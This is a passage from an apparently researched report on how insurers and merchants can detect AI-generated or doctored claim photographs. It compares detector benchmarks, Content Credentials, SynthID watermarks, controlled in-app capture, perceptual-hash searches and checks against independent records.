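The researchers also found the original photographs for 20 of the edited images. A system was correct on a pair only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, with 8 of the 20 pairs correct, and PE-518 got none. On 17 of the pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both pictures.

One pair of images closely resembles a claims dispute. As in the Zunyi case described earlier, someone had submitted an edited photograph as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. The edit had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 systems told the edited photograph from the original.

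The visual detectors' scores were slightly more informative than their verdicts. B-Free scored the edit higher than its original in 13 of the 20 pairs, although it classified both images correctly in only 4. Three other detectors each ranked 14 pairs correctly, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. Ranking the two images would help an insurer that already had an earlier photograph of the same car, but a person could then compare them directly.

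### How far the results apply to claims photographs

The fakes in WildAIGC-Bench mostly concern public events, and general-purpose models can use what they have learned about those events. Given a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi-K3 stated that the real sign had survived the January 2025 wildfires and called the picture fake. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture because the smoke and firelight were consistent. Models have no such background knowledge about a claimant's car door. Some of the fakes had also been online for months, along with articles explaining that they were fake, so a model may have seen them in training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the results.

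Surrounding text helped the general-purpose models too. The researchers could compare the original post with the cropped picture for 126 of the fakes. Cropping lowered their average recall by 12.8 points, and by 45 points in the 12 posts where it removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. Visual detectors gained 5 points from cropping, probably because the fake then filled more of the picture. Companies that use visual detectors on screenshots may therefore get better results by cropping to the photograph first.

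The test by Tan and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to claims work. The best of its four models caught about the same share of fakes as Gemini-3.8-Flash did on public events. But the models' errors were strongly correlated, so asking a second general-purpose model would add little.

Five news sites supplied 565 of the 638 genuine photographs used to measure false positives, so most were probably press pictures rather than hurried phone photographs. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested B-Free on genuine pictures that X users had shared with misleading captions. It flagged 27.8% of them, compared with 3.1% of the genuine photographs in WildAIGC-Bench. Software did most of the labelling of the X pictures, and a hand check of a sample agreed with 92% of its labels for this group, so mislabelled pictures may explain part of the difference.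 Even so, an insurer can't assume that a published false positive rate will apply to its own customers' photographs.

### Compression, resizing and recapture

*Learning Continuous Source Responses*, a paper that introduces a detector named CuRe, measured the effect of JPEG compression by itself on wholly generated and genuine pictures. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives the balanced accuracy of five detectors, in percent, at three quality settings:

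| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 85.8 | 74.7 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

Compression cut GAPL's score by 17 points and that of CuRe, the paper's own detector, by 2, so compression does not always cause a large loss. Resizing affected different detectors. Halving the size of the images cut DRCT's score by 10 points but did not lower GAPL's.

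Compression can harm honest customers by changing the scores of genuine photographs. When Xu and colleagues saved the same 80 photographs in many sizes and formats, scores typically shifted by 0.91 standard deviations before correction. If genuine scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 5%, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. An upload page that raises every genuine photograph's score by 0.91 standard deviations would then cause about 23% of them to be flagged. A format that lowers scores by the same amount would reduce false alarms to under 1%, but fakes in that format would probably be easier to miss.

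A claims photograph usually goes through several processing steps. Pictures are compressed and resized again as they move between platforms, so *GlobalForge* (2026) introduces a benchmark that applies chains of operations to images, sometimes repeating an operation at a different strength.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that tested detectors on pictures from 42 generators. The organisers put half of the test pictures through one to five of 36 kinds of processing, including blur, noise, compression and attempts to erase watermarks. The winning team, from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, reached an AUC of 0.997 on clean pictures and 0.972 on processed ones. The ninth-placed team reached 0.995 on clean pictures but only 0.834 on processed ones. Given one fake and one genuine picture,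 a detector with an AUC of 0.972 rates the genuine one as more likely to be fake about once in 36 comparisons, and a detector with an AUC of 0.834 does so about once in six.

The leading entries combined several very large vision models and trained them on deliberately damaged pictures. The winners also bought pictures from commercial generators through the companies' APIs. The runner-up's system processes about 2.2 pictures a second on one data-centre graphics processor, fast enough to check a million claims photographs in a little over five days. Two members of the winning team later co-wrote WildAIGC-Bench, but the 24 systems it tests don't include their winning entry, so nobody has published that entry's score on circulating fakes.

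The contest's organisers then made a harder test, described in *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). Its most difficult part uses genuine and generated pictures that closely resemble each other in subject and quality. The best existing specialised detector reached an AUC of only 0.550 on processed versions of these pictures. The median AUC of general-purpose models fell from 0.625 on clean pictures to 0.538 on processed ones. Processing made these models label more pictures as fake, including genuine ones. The specialised detectors mostly made more errors on both genuine and fake pictures, and repeated compression in particular caused them to miss fakes.

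Recapture means photographing a picture on a screen or on paper, which gives a fake the noise and lens traces of a real camera. Another collection, RRDataset, covers recapture, screenshots and transmission through real platforms. When Yu and colleagues ran their visual detectors on it, B-Free caught 48% of the fakes, compared with 94% in a standard collection of generated pictures. They reported one score per detector for all these conditions together, so the share of the drop due to recapture is unknown. PE-518 still caught 82% of the fakes in RRDataset, so damaged files alone can't explain its failure on WildAIGC-Bench. The small edits and unfamiliar sources in that benchmark probably matter too.

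Forgers can also process a finished fake to lower the score a detector gives it. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that doctored refund photographs already deceive both software and staff.

### Why detectors decay

The bell-curve example also shows why a detector can miss more fakes when a new image model appears. Suppose that fakes from a familiar generator score on average 2.5 standard deviations above genuine photographs, with the same spread. A threshold that flags 5% of genuine photographs then catches about 80% of the fakes. If a new generator leaves weaker or different traces, and its images average only 1 standard deviation above genuine photographs, the same threshold catches about 26%. The false positive rate stays at 5% because the genuine photographs haven't changed, so a company that monitors only complaints from wrongly flagged customers wouldn't notice the drop in detection.

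Chrysidis and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They took 10,866 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025 that users' notes had identified as AI-generated, added an equal number of genuine ones, and ran six fixed systems on them. Recall fell over the period for all six:

| System | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (visual detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (visual detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
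| Gemma 3 (general-purpose model) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose model) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

With each newer year of pictures, RINE lost about 14 points and B-Free about 12. False positive rates stayed roughly stable. The decline of the general-purpose models may be slightly exaggerated, since their training data could have included some of the older pictures. The fakes also include only those that users noticed, so the most convincing ones are missing.

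Predicting fairly how well a detector will work in the future requires testing it in chronological order. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) runs its experiments on AI-GenBench, which covers 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024. The paper explains that researchers train detectors on the older generators and test them on the later ones. A company that buys a detector today is in the same position, because it will have to use it on images from newer generators.

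### What retraining restores

Developers can retrain a detector on pictures from new generators. Gushchin and colleagues did so in *REALIS* with 1.1 million pictures, using only the commoner kinds of damage in training and holding back others, such as compression by neural networks, for the test. RINE is typical of the detectors that gained most on clean pictures. The table gives its AUC before and after:

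| Test pictures | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, an older benchmark | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| REALIS validation set, clean | 0.536 | 0.975 |
| REALIS hardest set, clean | 0.547 | 0.851 |
| REALIS hardest set, processed | 0.443 | 0.634 |

Retraining recovered almost all of the lost performance on clean pictures of moderate difficulty, some of which came from the same generators as the training set. It recovered much less on the hardest processed pictures, where the best retrained detector of any design scored 0.752. Retraining also made RINE worse on the old benchmark. A company that updates its detector should therefore keep testing it on older fakes, since a forger can still use a two-year-old model.

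Retraining gives some protection against even newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares several detectors trained on the same collection. B-Free's AUC fell modestly, from 0.916 over 33 generators to 0.888 over the 14 released after December 2024. DINO-MAC's fell from 0.915 to 0.856. SPAI's did not fall, but it was only about 0.82 on both sets.

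A detector may need a new threshold even if it still tends to score generated images above real ones. In *REALIS*, a retrained detector named DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 on pictures from one recent generator, but it caught only 35% of them at the usual threshold of 0.5. An insurer would need to reset the threshold using its own recent photographs after each update and after any change to its upload page.

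### Sellers' figures and independent tests

A detector's advertised 98% accuracy can be correct for the seller's test pictures and still be weak evidence of how it will perform on a customer's claims. *HEDGE* (2026) reports that a combination of several detectors averaged 98.3% balanced accuracy on five standard benchmarks. However, one of the five shares data sources with the pictures used to train parts of the system, and most of the generators in standard benchmarks are no longer new. RINE scored 0.973 on GenImage but only 0.547 on clean modern pictures.

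For commercial detectors, the most useful independent evidence comes from a test of pictures that imitate official or professional documents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SynCred-Bench*, used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 false notices, news pages, screenshots, charts, exam papers and records. The records, 100 in all, included invoices, receipts, order pages and certificates. For comparison, the researchers gathered 450 real images of the same kinds. The table gives the results for three commercial services and three general-purpose models, in percent:

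| System | Recall, all fakes | Recall, records | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 75.2 | 78 | 0.9 |
| Sightengine | 54.6 | 48 | 5.6 |
| AI or Not | 53.7 | 67 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5 | 90 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5 | 21 | 2.4 |

Hive was clearly the best of the commercial services, wrongly flagging four images out of 450. With so few errors, its true false positive rate for images of this kind could be as high as about 2%. Sightengine and AI or Not missed nearly half of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of the false records than any commercial service, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed most pictures from OpenAI's image model. Average recall across all 15 multimodal models tested was 31.2%.

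Results from three open-source detectors show why recall means little without the false-positive rate. One caught 78.7% of the fakes, more than Hive, but it also flagged 69.1% of the real images. At a threshold where it flagged no more than 5% of real images, it caught 2.5% of the fakes.

Commercial detectors have an advantage over published ones because their owners can keep retraining them. When *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested Hive on pictures from GPT-Image-2, Hive most often named that model as the source, which suggests it had trained on the model's output. Its results on GPT-Image-2 may therefore overstate how well it would do on a new generator it hasn't trained on. Buyers can rarely judge this from a single accuracy figure because it doesn't include which generators the seller used for training.

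An insurer can get a more relevant figure from its own files. It could take 500 photographs of damage that a repairer later confirmed, have current image models add false damage to 500 pictures of intact cars, and send all 1,000 through its normal upload page before running the detector on them. If the detector flagged 5 of the genuine photographs, the false positive rate would be 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.4% to 2.3%. The insurer should report recall separately for small and large dents, because small local edits are the hardest to detect, and repeat the trial whenever a major new image model is released.

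## Signatures, watermarks and controlled capture

Detectors infer a picture's origin from its pixels, and they tend to perform worse as new image models appear. Recording the origin when the picture is made avoids that guesswork. A camera can sign a photograph at capture, an image generator can hide a mark in its output, and an insurer can have customers photograph damage inside its own app.

### What a Content Credential contains

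Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose more than 300 members include Google and OpenAI, publishes the standard for them. If a driver photographs a cracked rear bumper with a Google Pixel 10, the phone's camera app attaches such a record to the picture.

According to C2PA (2025), the record has three parts. The first is a set of assertions, or statements about the picture. They must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which ties the record to this particular file. The second part is a summary that connects the assertions to the signer. The standard calls this summary a "claim", which is unrelated to an insurance claim. The third part is a digital signature on the summary.

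The hard binding uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and changing a single byte of the file changes about half of them. If *B* stands for the bytes of the picture, the camera app computes

*h = H(B)*

and stores *h* in the hard binding. It then hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in the summary *C*, and signs the summary with a secret key *k*:

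*s = Sign(k, C)*

A claims office can check *s* with the matching public key, which comes with the record. If a forger lengthens the crack, the hash of the altered picture no longer equals *h*. Replacing *h* changes the assertion that contains it, so that assertion no longer matches its hash in *C*. Updating that hash in *C* invalidates *s*. To make a new signature, the forger would need *k*, which the phone's security hardware protects.

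Since May 2025, C2PA's specification has let programs leave ordinary metadata fields out of the hash. Someone could change the date in those fields without breaking the signature, so an insurer should rely only on dates inside the signed record.

### Who vouches for the signer

Anyone can create a key and sign a fake with it, so a signature is useful only if a trustworthy organisation has vouched for the key by issuing a certificate, as certificate authorities do for websites. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it accepts, and camera and software makers can join a programme to show that their products meet its security requirements.

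Since January 2024, the standard has treated the signer as hardware or software rather than a person. The certificate on the bumper photograph therefore shows that a genuine Pixel camera app took it, but not who was holding the phone.

Google (2025) describes how the phone obtains this certificate. The phone creates a new key, and its security hardware produces evidence that the app is genuine and the device is secure, a process called attestation. Google's certificate authority checks the evidence and issues the certificate without asking for a user account. The camera app uses each key for exactly one picture, so nobody can link two photographs by comparing their keys. This protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents an insurer from using the keys to discover that one phone took the pictures for ten supposedly unrelated claims.

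Certificates expire, so records often include a trusted time-stamp, which normally comes from an outside server. The Pixel 10 can produce one offline, using a clock separate from the one its owner can set. That clock keeps running without a connection as long as the phone stays on. If a driver has no signal in an underground car park, the stamp is much better evidence of the time than the date in ordinary metadata. Google says the security of the whole system depends on an intact app and operating system with the latest patches.

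### What a claims office sees

If the driver crops the photograph in an editor that supports the standard, the editor writes a new record when it exports the picture. The record lists the edit and names the camera's photograph as the "parent". The editor also checks the parent's record and stores the result.

A false image can carry an intact provenance record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company has attached Content Credentials to generated images since 2024, and its signature is as valid as a camera's. Someone can also open a fake with no record in editing software and export a signed copy. The new record starts with a picture of unknown origin, which someone who checked only the signature would miss.

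C2PA grades records as Well-Formed, Valid or Trusted. A Well-Formed record follows the format. A Valid one also has a correct signature and a certificate that had not expired or been revoked. A Trusted one also has a signer whose certificate the checking software recognises, normally through an authority on its list. A forger with a home-made certificate can reach Valid, so a claims office should accept only Trusted records, and then look at how the picture began:

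| Result of the check | What it shows about the bumper photograph |
|---|---|
| Trusted, from a camera app, no edits | The app took this picture, and the signed content has not changed since |
| Trusted, from an editor, with a camera photograph as parent | The picture started as a photograph and went through the listed edits |
| Trusted, from an image generator | An image model made or altered the picture |
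| Trusted, from an editor, with a parent of unknown origin | Only what happened after the editor opened it |
| Valid, but from an unrecognised signer | Little more than an unsigned picture would |
| Hash does not match | The file changed after signing, perhaps only because an app resized it |
| No record | Nothing about its origin |

Photos from honest customers will often give the last two results. OpenAI warns that uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can strip or break the record. An insurer can prevent some of this by reading the record before its upload page resizes the picture.

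The standard also offers a way to recover a lost record. If the signer has stored a copy in an online repository, software can find it through a watermark in the picture or through a fingerprint, a set of numbers that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. Fingerprints can also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint.

Apple takes a different approach on the iPhone 18 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026. Apple (2026) describes a camera mode in which the sensor signs the data it captures and Apple's servers turn that data into a reference image that nobody can alter. A viewer compares the photograph with this image. This would suit a claims office, which could check whether the sensor had recorded a crack even if the driver later brightened the photograph. 9to5Mac reports that owners can also share the signed images.

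Few customers can supply such an image yet. The phone costs at least $1,199, and users have to opt in. At launch, Apple did not offer the feature in China, and people in the EU could view reference images but not capture them. Most drivers' phones still can't sign a photograph this way, so requiring a signature would turn away many honest claims.

### How a generator hides a watermark

A watermark is a signal in an image's pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that removes a signed record. By May 2026, Google had put SynthID, one of the most widely used watermarks, in more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*).

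Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* how Google's watermark works. Google adds the mark after an image model has finished a picture, so one system works for every model. A neural network, the encoder *f*, adds the mark by turning the picture *x* into an almost identical one, *f(x)*. A second network, the decoder *g*, returns +1 if it finds the mark in a picture and −1 if it doesn't.

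During training, a program alters both marked and unmarked pictures with a random everyday change *τ*, such as compression, resizing or a photo filter. It then adjusts the two networks to get as close as possible to

*g(τ(f(x))) = +1* and *g(τ(x)) = −1*, while keeping *d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε*

Here *d* measures how different two pictures look and *ε* is the largest difference allowed. A higher *ε* would make the mark more robust but easier to see. The encoder can also hide a short message in the mark, for example to identify which model made the picture.

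Engineers set the watermark decoder's threshold so that it rarely flags an unmarked picture. When Gowal and colleagues compared a version of SynthID with rival systems, they set every system to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Pictures with few colours or large uniform areas are harder to mark without a visible change. These probably include generated receipts, which are mostly black text on white paper.

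### What a watermark check can show

A dishonest driver might photograph their undamaged bumper, ask ChatGPT to add a crack, and send the insurer a screenshot of the result. The screenshot has no Content Credentials, but it probably still contains a watermark. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding the SynthID watermark to images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface. Since 31 July 2026, companies have been able to connect OpenAI's checker to their own software, so an insurer could check every uploaded photograph.

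That checker looks only for signals from OpenAI's tools. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a separate detector, now open to everyone, that covers Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

A watermark doesn't prove that the damage is fake. OpenAI says its checker looks for signals that its tools "processed" a file, so a driver who asked ChatGPT to brighten a dark photograph of a real crack could get back a watermarked picture. Such cases will become more common because Apple plans to add SynthID to most pictures that people edit with its AI tools, depending on the edit. Insurers should treat a detection as a good reason to ask for the original photograph, and refuse the claim only if further evidence supports refusal.

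A missing watermark is even less informative. The picture may be a genuine photograph, or come from a company that doesn't use a mark the checker can read. A forger may have run a downloadable model such as Qwen-Image 2.1 at home, with no service to add the mark, or made the picture with ChatGPT before May 2026. People can also remove watermarks, so OpenAI's tool gives no firm result when it finds no signal. A claims system that treated every picture without a watermark as genuine would miss forgeries made with unmarked tools.

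### Labelling duties in China and the EU

Governments now require many AI companies to mark what their systems produce. According to a review of image models by Wu and colleagues, China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover services that generate or distribute AI content. The rules require both explicit labels, which people can see, and implicit ones, which software can read.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which sets transparency duties, took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking in June 2026.

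These rules should raise the share of careless forgeries that carry a mark, but they will do less about determined forgers. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home becomes responsible for complying with the law, and a person planning to defraud an insurer has little reason to label the evidence.

Wider labelling could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Google cites research showing that when only AI-made content is labelled, people wrongly assume that unlabelled content is free of AI, which researchers call the implied truth effect. For its Pixel phones, Google therefore divides pictures into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without. The same division would help claims staff, who would then treat an unmarked photograph as unverified.

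A label describes how someone made a picture but doesn't establish whether the accompanying story is true. Wu and colleagues mention a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China. The post was labelled as AI-generated, but the authorities still detained the person who published it.

### Taking the photograph in the insurer's app

In controlled capture, the insurer collects the photograph directly from the camera, so it does not need to trace the file's history. *Fake damage images in seconds* (Navarrina, 2026) describes the version that Bdeo and similar companies offer to motor insurers. Customers have to photograph the damage on the spot in a secure app, which checks the location and time and blocks manipulated or AI-generated pictures.

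A secure design could work as follows. When the driver reports the bumper, the insurer's server creates a random number *r* and sends it to the app. The app opens the phone's camera and gives the driver no way to choose a stored picture. When the driver takes the photograph, the app signs its hash together with *r*, the claim number *n*, the time *t* and the location *l*:

*s = Sign(k, H(B) ‖ r ‖ n ‖ t ‖ l)*

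The symbol ‖ means that the app writes the items one after another. The server accepts the picture only if the signature is correct and *r* is a number it issued a few minutes earlier for that claim. A forger can't reuse a picture from an older session, because it would contain the wrong *r*.

A modified copy of the app could skip the camera and sign any file. Device attestation makes this much harder, because the server can require evidence from the phone's hardware that the genuine app is running on a secure device. Google invites other Android developers to build on the same tools that its camera app uses. The strongest protection requires suitable hardware, so an insurer must decide how to handle older phones.

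The time is more reliable than the location because the server can check the time against its own clock, while the phone calculates its location from outside signals, which a forger can imitate. The location is still useful when it contradicts the claim. If the driver reported leaving the car at a repair shop in Leeds and the recorded location was in Birmingham, a reviewer would have something specific to ask about.

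### Photographing a screen

A genuine app on a genuine phone can still photograph a false picture on a computer screen. The signature, time and location would all be correct.

Prompted angles help to expose this. If the app asks the driver to move the phone sideways by a distance *b*, an object at distance *Z* shifts across the picture by about

*fb / Z*

pixels, where *f* is now the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a typical phone, *f* might be 3,000. After a 10-centimetre move, a bumper 1 metre away shifts by 300 pixels and a garage wall 2 metres away shifts by 150. On a flat screen facing the camera, the bumper and the wall are the same distance from the phone, so they shift together. Software can look for that difference.

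The test is good evidence that the camera faced a real car, but it can't confirm a small dent. The bottom of a dent 1 centimetre deep is 1.01 metres from the camera, so by the same calculation it shifts by 297 pixels, compared with 300 for the surrounding surface. A shaky hand or heavy compression could hide a difference of three pixels.

Image models can produce matching views of an invented object, so requests for photos from specific angles work best when the photos must be taken inside the app. A forger would then have to display each view on a screen in front of the camera.

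On a live video call, staff can make requests that a forger can't prepare for, such as asking the driver to press on the cracked plastic. Some forgers won't answer the call, as may have happened with Boll & Branch's torn sheets. Others could try to feed false video into the call, so a call inside the insurer's own attested app gives better protection than one on an ordinary video service.

Calls may take less staff time than one would expect. If an insurer the size of Travelers, with 1.5 million claims a year, made a five-minute call on one in ten, it would spend 12,500 hours a year on calls, roughly the work of seven full-time staff. Arranging the calls and following up with customers who miss them would add to that.

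### Honest customers who cannot comply

Navarrina's article gives no figures for how many forgeries controlled capture stops or how many customers abandon it. The figures it does give measure opinion and come from a company that sells capture software. According to these figures, 94% of claims handlers believe that people use AI to manipulate at least 5% of claims, and 93% suspect that claims of $500 to $1,000 are especially vulnerable.

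Many shoppers might refuse controlled capture, since one participant described to Zhang and colleagues a reluctance to film unboxings. Drivers making car claims have more money at stake and may be more patient, but some will have an old phone or a broken camera, some won't want to install an app, and others will already have had the bumper repaired.

Even when only a small share of honest customers can't complete controlled capture, they can outnumber the forgers it stops. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 100 rest on false files. If controlled capture blocks all 100 but 5% of the 9,900 honest customers can't complete it, 495 of them need another way to claim, about five for every forgery stopped.

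The design of that alternative matters as much as the app. If customers who report a problem can simply upload a photograph, forgers will report one to avoid the app. A video call from a borrowed phone or a visit from an adjuster would be safer, though slower. An insurer that tests controlled capture should publish, or at least record, how many customers fail to finish, which phones they own, and how many are paid through the alternative.

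### Staged damage

The table shows how each method would handle different false claims for the bumper. The second column assumes that the insurer accepts only pictures with a camera's Content Credentials.

| False claim | Camera credentials | Watermark check | Controlled capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of another car copied from a website | Stops it unless the copy kept its signed record | Misses it | Stops the upload |
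| Crack added by an image model, or a wholly generated bumper | Stops the file | Catches it if a readable mark survives | Stops the file, but someone might photograph a screen |
| Crack from two years ago, photographed today | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Bumper broken on purpose | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The photograph is genuine in the last two rows. C2PA likewise explains that Content Credentials don't judge whether the recorded information is "true". A driver who breaks the bumper with a hammer and then follows every instruction in the app will produce a correctly signed photograph with an accurate time and place, but the claim will still be false.

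Controlled capture could make such a claim more likely to be paid if the insurer lowers its other checks for customers who use the app. The insurer would be safer treating a successful capture only as evidence of how the car looked when it was photographed. To find out when and how the bumper broke, the insurer needs other evidence, such as earlier photographs, repair records or an inspection of the car.

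## Checking the claim against records and the object itself

Checking a claim against other records or the object itself tests the customer's account of events rather than the image. These checks can expose a false claim even when the picture looks perfect or is genuine, as with staged damage. Some cost almost nothing per claim, but others cost more than a cheap item, such as a mug, is worth.

### Searching for pictures that someone has used before

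A claimant may copy a picture from a website or reuse one from a claim that has already been paid elsewhere. An ordinary file hash, like the one in a Content Credential, can't be used to find copies that an app has re-saved. Search software instead uses a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

*MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image collection, describes a common version called pHash. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels and applies the same kind of frequency calculation that JPEG uses. It keeps the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns and finds their median. Numbers above the median become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a 64-bit fingerprint. To compare pictures *A* and *B*, the software counts the bits that differ. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) writes this as

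*d(A, B) = Σ [hₖ(A) ≠ hₖ(B)]*

where *hₖ* is bit *k* of a fingerprint and the bracket equals 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a photograph of a dented door gave only eight numbers: 52, −31, 18, 7, −12, 3, −4 and 25. Their median is 5, and writing 1 for each number above it and 0 for each number below it gives the fingerprint 10110001. After a messaging app has compressed the picture, the numbers might be 50, −30, 17, 4, −11, 6, −5 and 24. The median is still 5, but the fingerprint becomes 10100101. The two fingerprints differ in two of the eight bits, while those of unrelated pictures would differ in about four.

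Mirroring or heavily cropping a picture defeats this method. The method also produces false matches, because the fingerprint records little more than the layout. *MONET* shows unrelated pictures whose fingerprints differ by a single bit, and close-ups of two different white doors, each with a dark scratch across the middle, could match in the same way.

The *MONET* team therefore ran a second search with features from a neural network. Software often compares two lists of features, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity:

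*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)*

The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses DINOv2, a network trained to produce similar features for a picture and its cropped, blurred or recoloured copies, and converts those features into bits for quick comparison.

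### The 2018 car-insurance system

A driver can photograph the same scratch again from another angle and claim a second time. Because the second photo is new, a perceptual hash would probably not match it to the first. *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence* (Li, Shen and Dong, 2018) describes a prototype for finding such repeat claims and for catching people who submit a picture of another car as if it were theirs.

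One study used 1,790 pictures of damaged cars found through three search engines, plus four or five pictures of each of 92 cars with minor damage, photographed in public car parks. A detection network learned to find the damaged area. The system then extracted features from the damage and from the whole car, joined them into one list and used cosine similarity to compare it with the lists for earlier claims.

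To imitate a repeat claim, the researchers took one damage picture of each car and searched for the same car among the remaining pictures. Searches using only features from the whole car ranked the right car first in 18 of 92 cases (19.6%). Adding features from the damaged area raised this to 52 (56.5%). A summary of the car's colours made the results worse, perhaps because many of the cars were similar colours.

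Every search in this test had a correct match on file, but most new claims at a real insurer would have none. The test therefore didn't measure how often the system would match an honest driver's scratch with a stranger's. The researchers intended a high score to prompt a person to look up the earlier claim, not to trigger a refusal. Newer networks would probably find more of the repeats.

### False matches in large archives

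In *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, Morra and Lamberti (2019) studied false matches using 201,961 photographs from 22,327 insurance claims, mostly for homes and business premises. The average claim had nine photographs, often including several of the same room, so an insurer has to ignore matches within a claim and look for matches between claims.

An archive of *N* pictures contains *N(N − 1)/2* pairs, or about 500 billion for a million pictures. A system that wrongly matched one pair in a billion would therefore raise 500 false alarms when comparing every picture with every other. In the study's best result, on a public collection of a million photographs, the system found 96% of the near-duplicates and wrongly matched 1.43 pairs in a million. At that rate, an insurer comparing one new photograph with a million on file would get one or two false matches on average.

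Such a search requires nothing from the customer and little computing, and the main expense is the staff time to review each match. A true match can show that a picture predates the loss, but the lack of a match does not show whether the damage is real.

### New pictures with old backgrounds

A newly generated image has no earlier copy to find, and neither does a new photograph edited to add a dent. Reusing a prompt doesn't create a duplicate either, because the model normally starts from different random noise. Participants told Zhang and colleagues that a dedicated search database for refund pictures was still being built and covered little.

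Forgers who work together may still leave links between their claims. If they add mould to one photograph of a durian in twenty different ways, all twenty pictures show the same table, shadows and box. Merchants in the interviews share suspicious pictures in group chats, which helps them notice identical backgrounds and reused defects. One platform worker said staff discover repeated flaws only "during the final summary", when they see many cases together.

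Software could look for claims whose photos share a background by leaving out the damaged area and comparing the rest of each picture. A shared background is weaker evidence than shared damage, since cars at one repair shop stand on the same floor and many buyers own the same table, but it is a reason to examine the claims together. A forger who has an AI model invent a new setting each time leaves no such link, although the accounts may still share a delivery address.

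### Comparing the claim with independent records

Records kept by someone other than the claimant are harder to forge than a photograph. Companies rarely publish the cost of checking these records, so the costs and delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Check | Cost and delay | What it can disprove | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle telematics | Low once the car has a device; minutes | A crash at the stated time, place or speed | Drivers, who agree to monitoring |
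| Weather records | Very low; seconds | Hail or flooding on the stated date | Insurer |
| Call to the garage | Staff time; hours or days | An invented or altered invoice | Insurer and garage |
| Photographs from before the loss | Low per picture; minutes at claim time | That old damage is new | All customers, including those who never claim |
| Packing video | Filming and storage for every parcel; minutes to review | That the photographed item is the one sent | Merchant |
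| Delivery data | Very low; seconds | The stated arrival date, or a missing item if the weight is unchanged | Carrier and shop |
| Account history | Very low; seconds | A claim to be a first-time complainant | Customers with many honest returns |

Telematics means recording a vehicle's movements through a device in the car or a phone app. A car that hits a wall at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) and stops in a tenth of a second decelerates at 83 m/s², whereas emergency braking reaches only about 10 m/s². A record with no sharp deceleration at the stated time would therefore contradict a claim for such a crash. A gentle scrape against a post might not stand out, though, and some devices record nothing while the car is parked.

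Weather data also have gaps, because a narrow hailstorm can miss the nearest station. A real storm makes false claims more plausible. In Allianz's food-spoilage scheme, for example, software that confirms a storm doesn't establish that any food spoiled.

A claims handler who phones a garage should look up the number independently, because a forger can print any number on a false invoice. Paying the garage directly also keeps the money from the forger. Neither step helps if the garage is part of the fraud. Wood, in *Sword of Damocles falls*, reports that an Australian police operation against false motor-injury claims put 21 people in prison, including lawyers, doctors and physiotherapists, whose confirmation an insurer would normally trust.

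Software can also compare the claim's own documents with each other. *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance* gave GPT-4V an accident photograph and a damage report, with a prompt to look for exaggerated losses. The model flagged some of the items as questionable. This comparison would not catch a forger who edits the photograph to match the report.

Photographs from before the loss are most useful for catching old damage claimed as new, which controlled capture doesn't detect. If a picture from the start of the policy shows the crack in the bumper, the driver can't credibly claim that it happened last week. A picture of an intact bumper is less informative, because the crack could have appeared at any time since.

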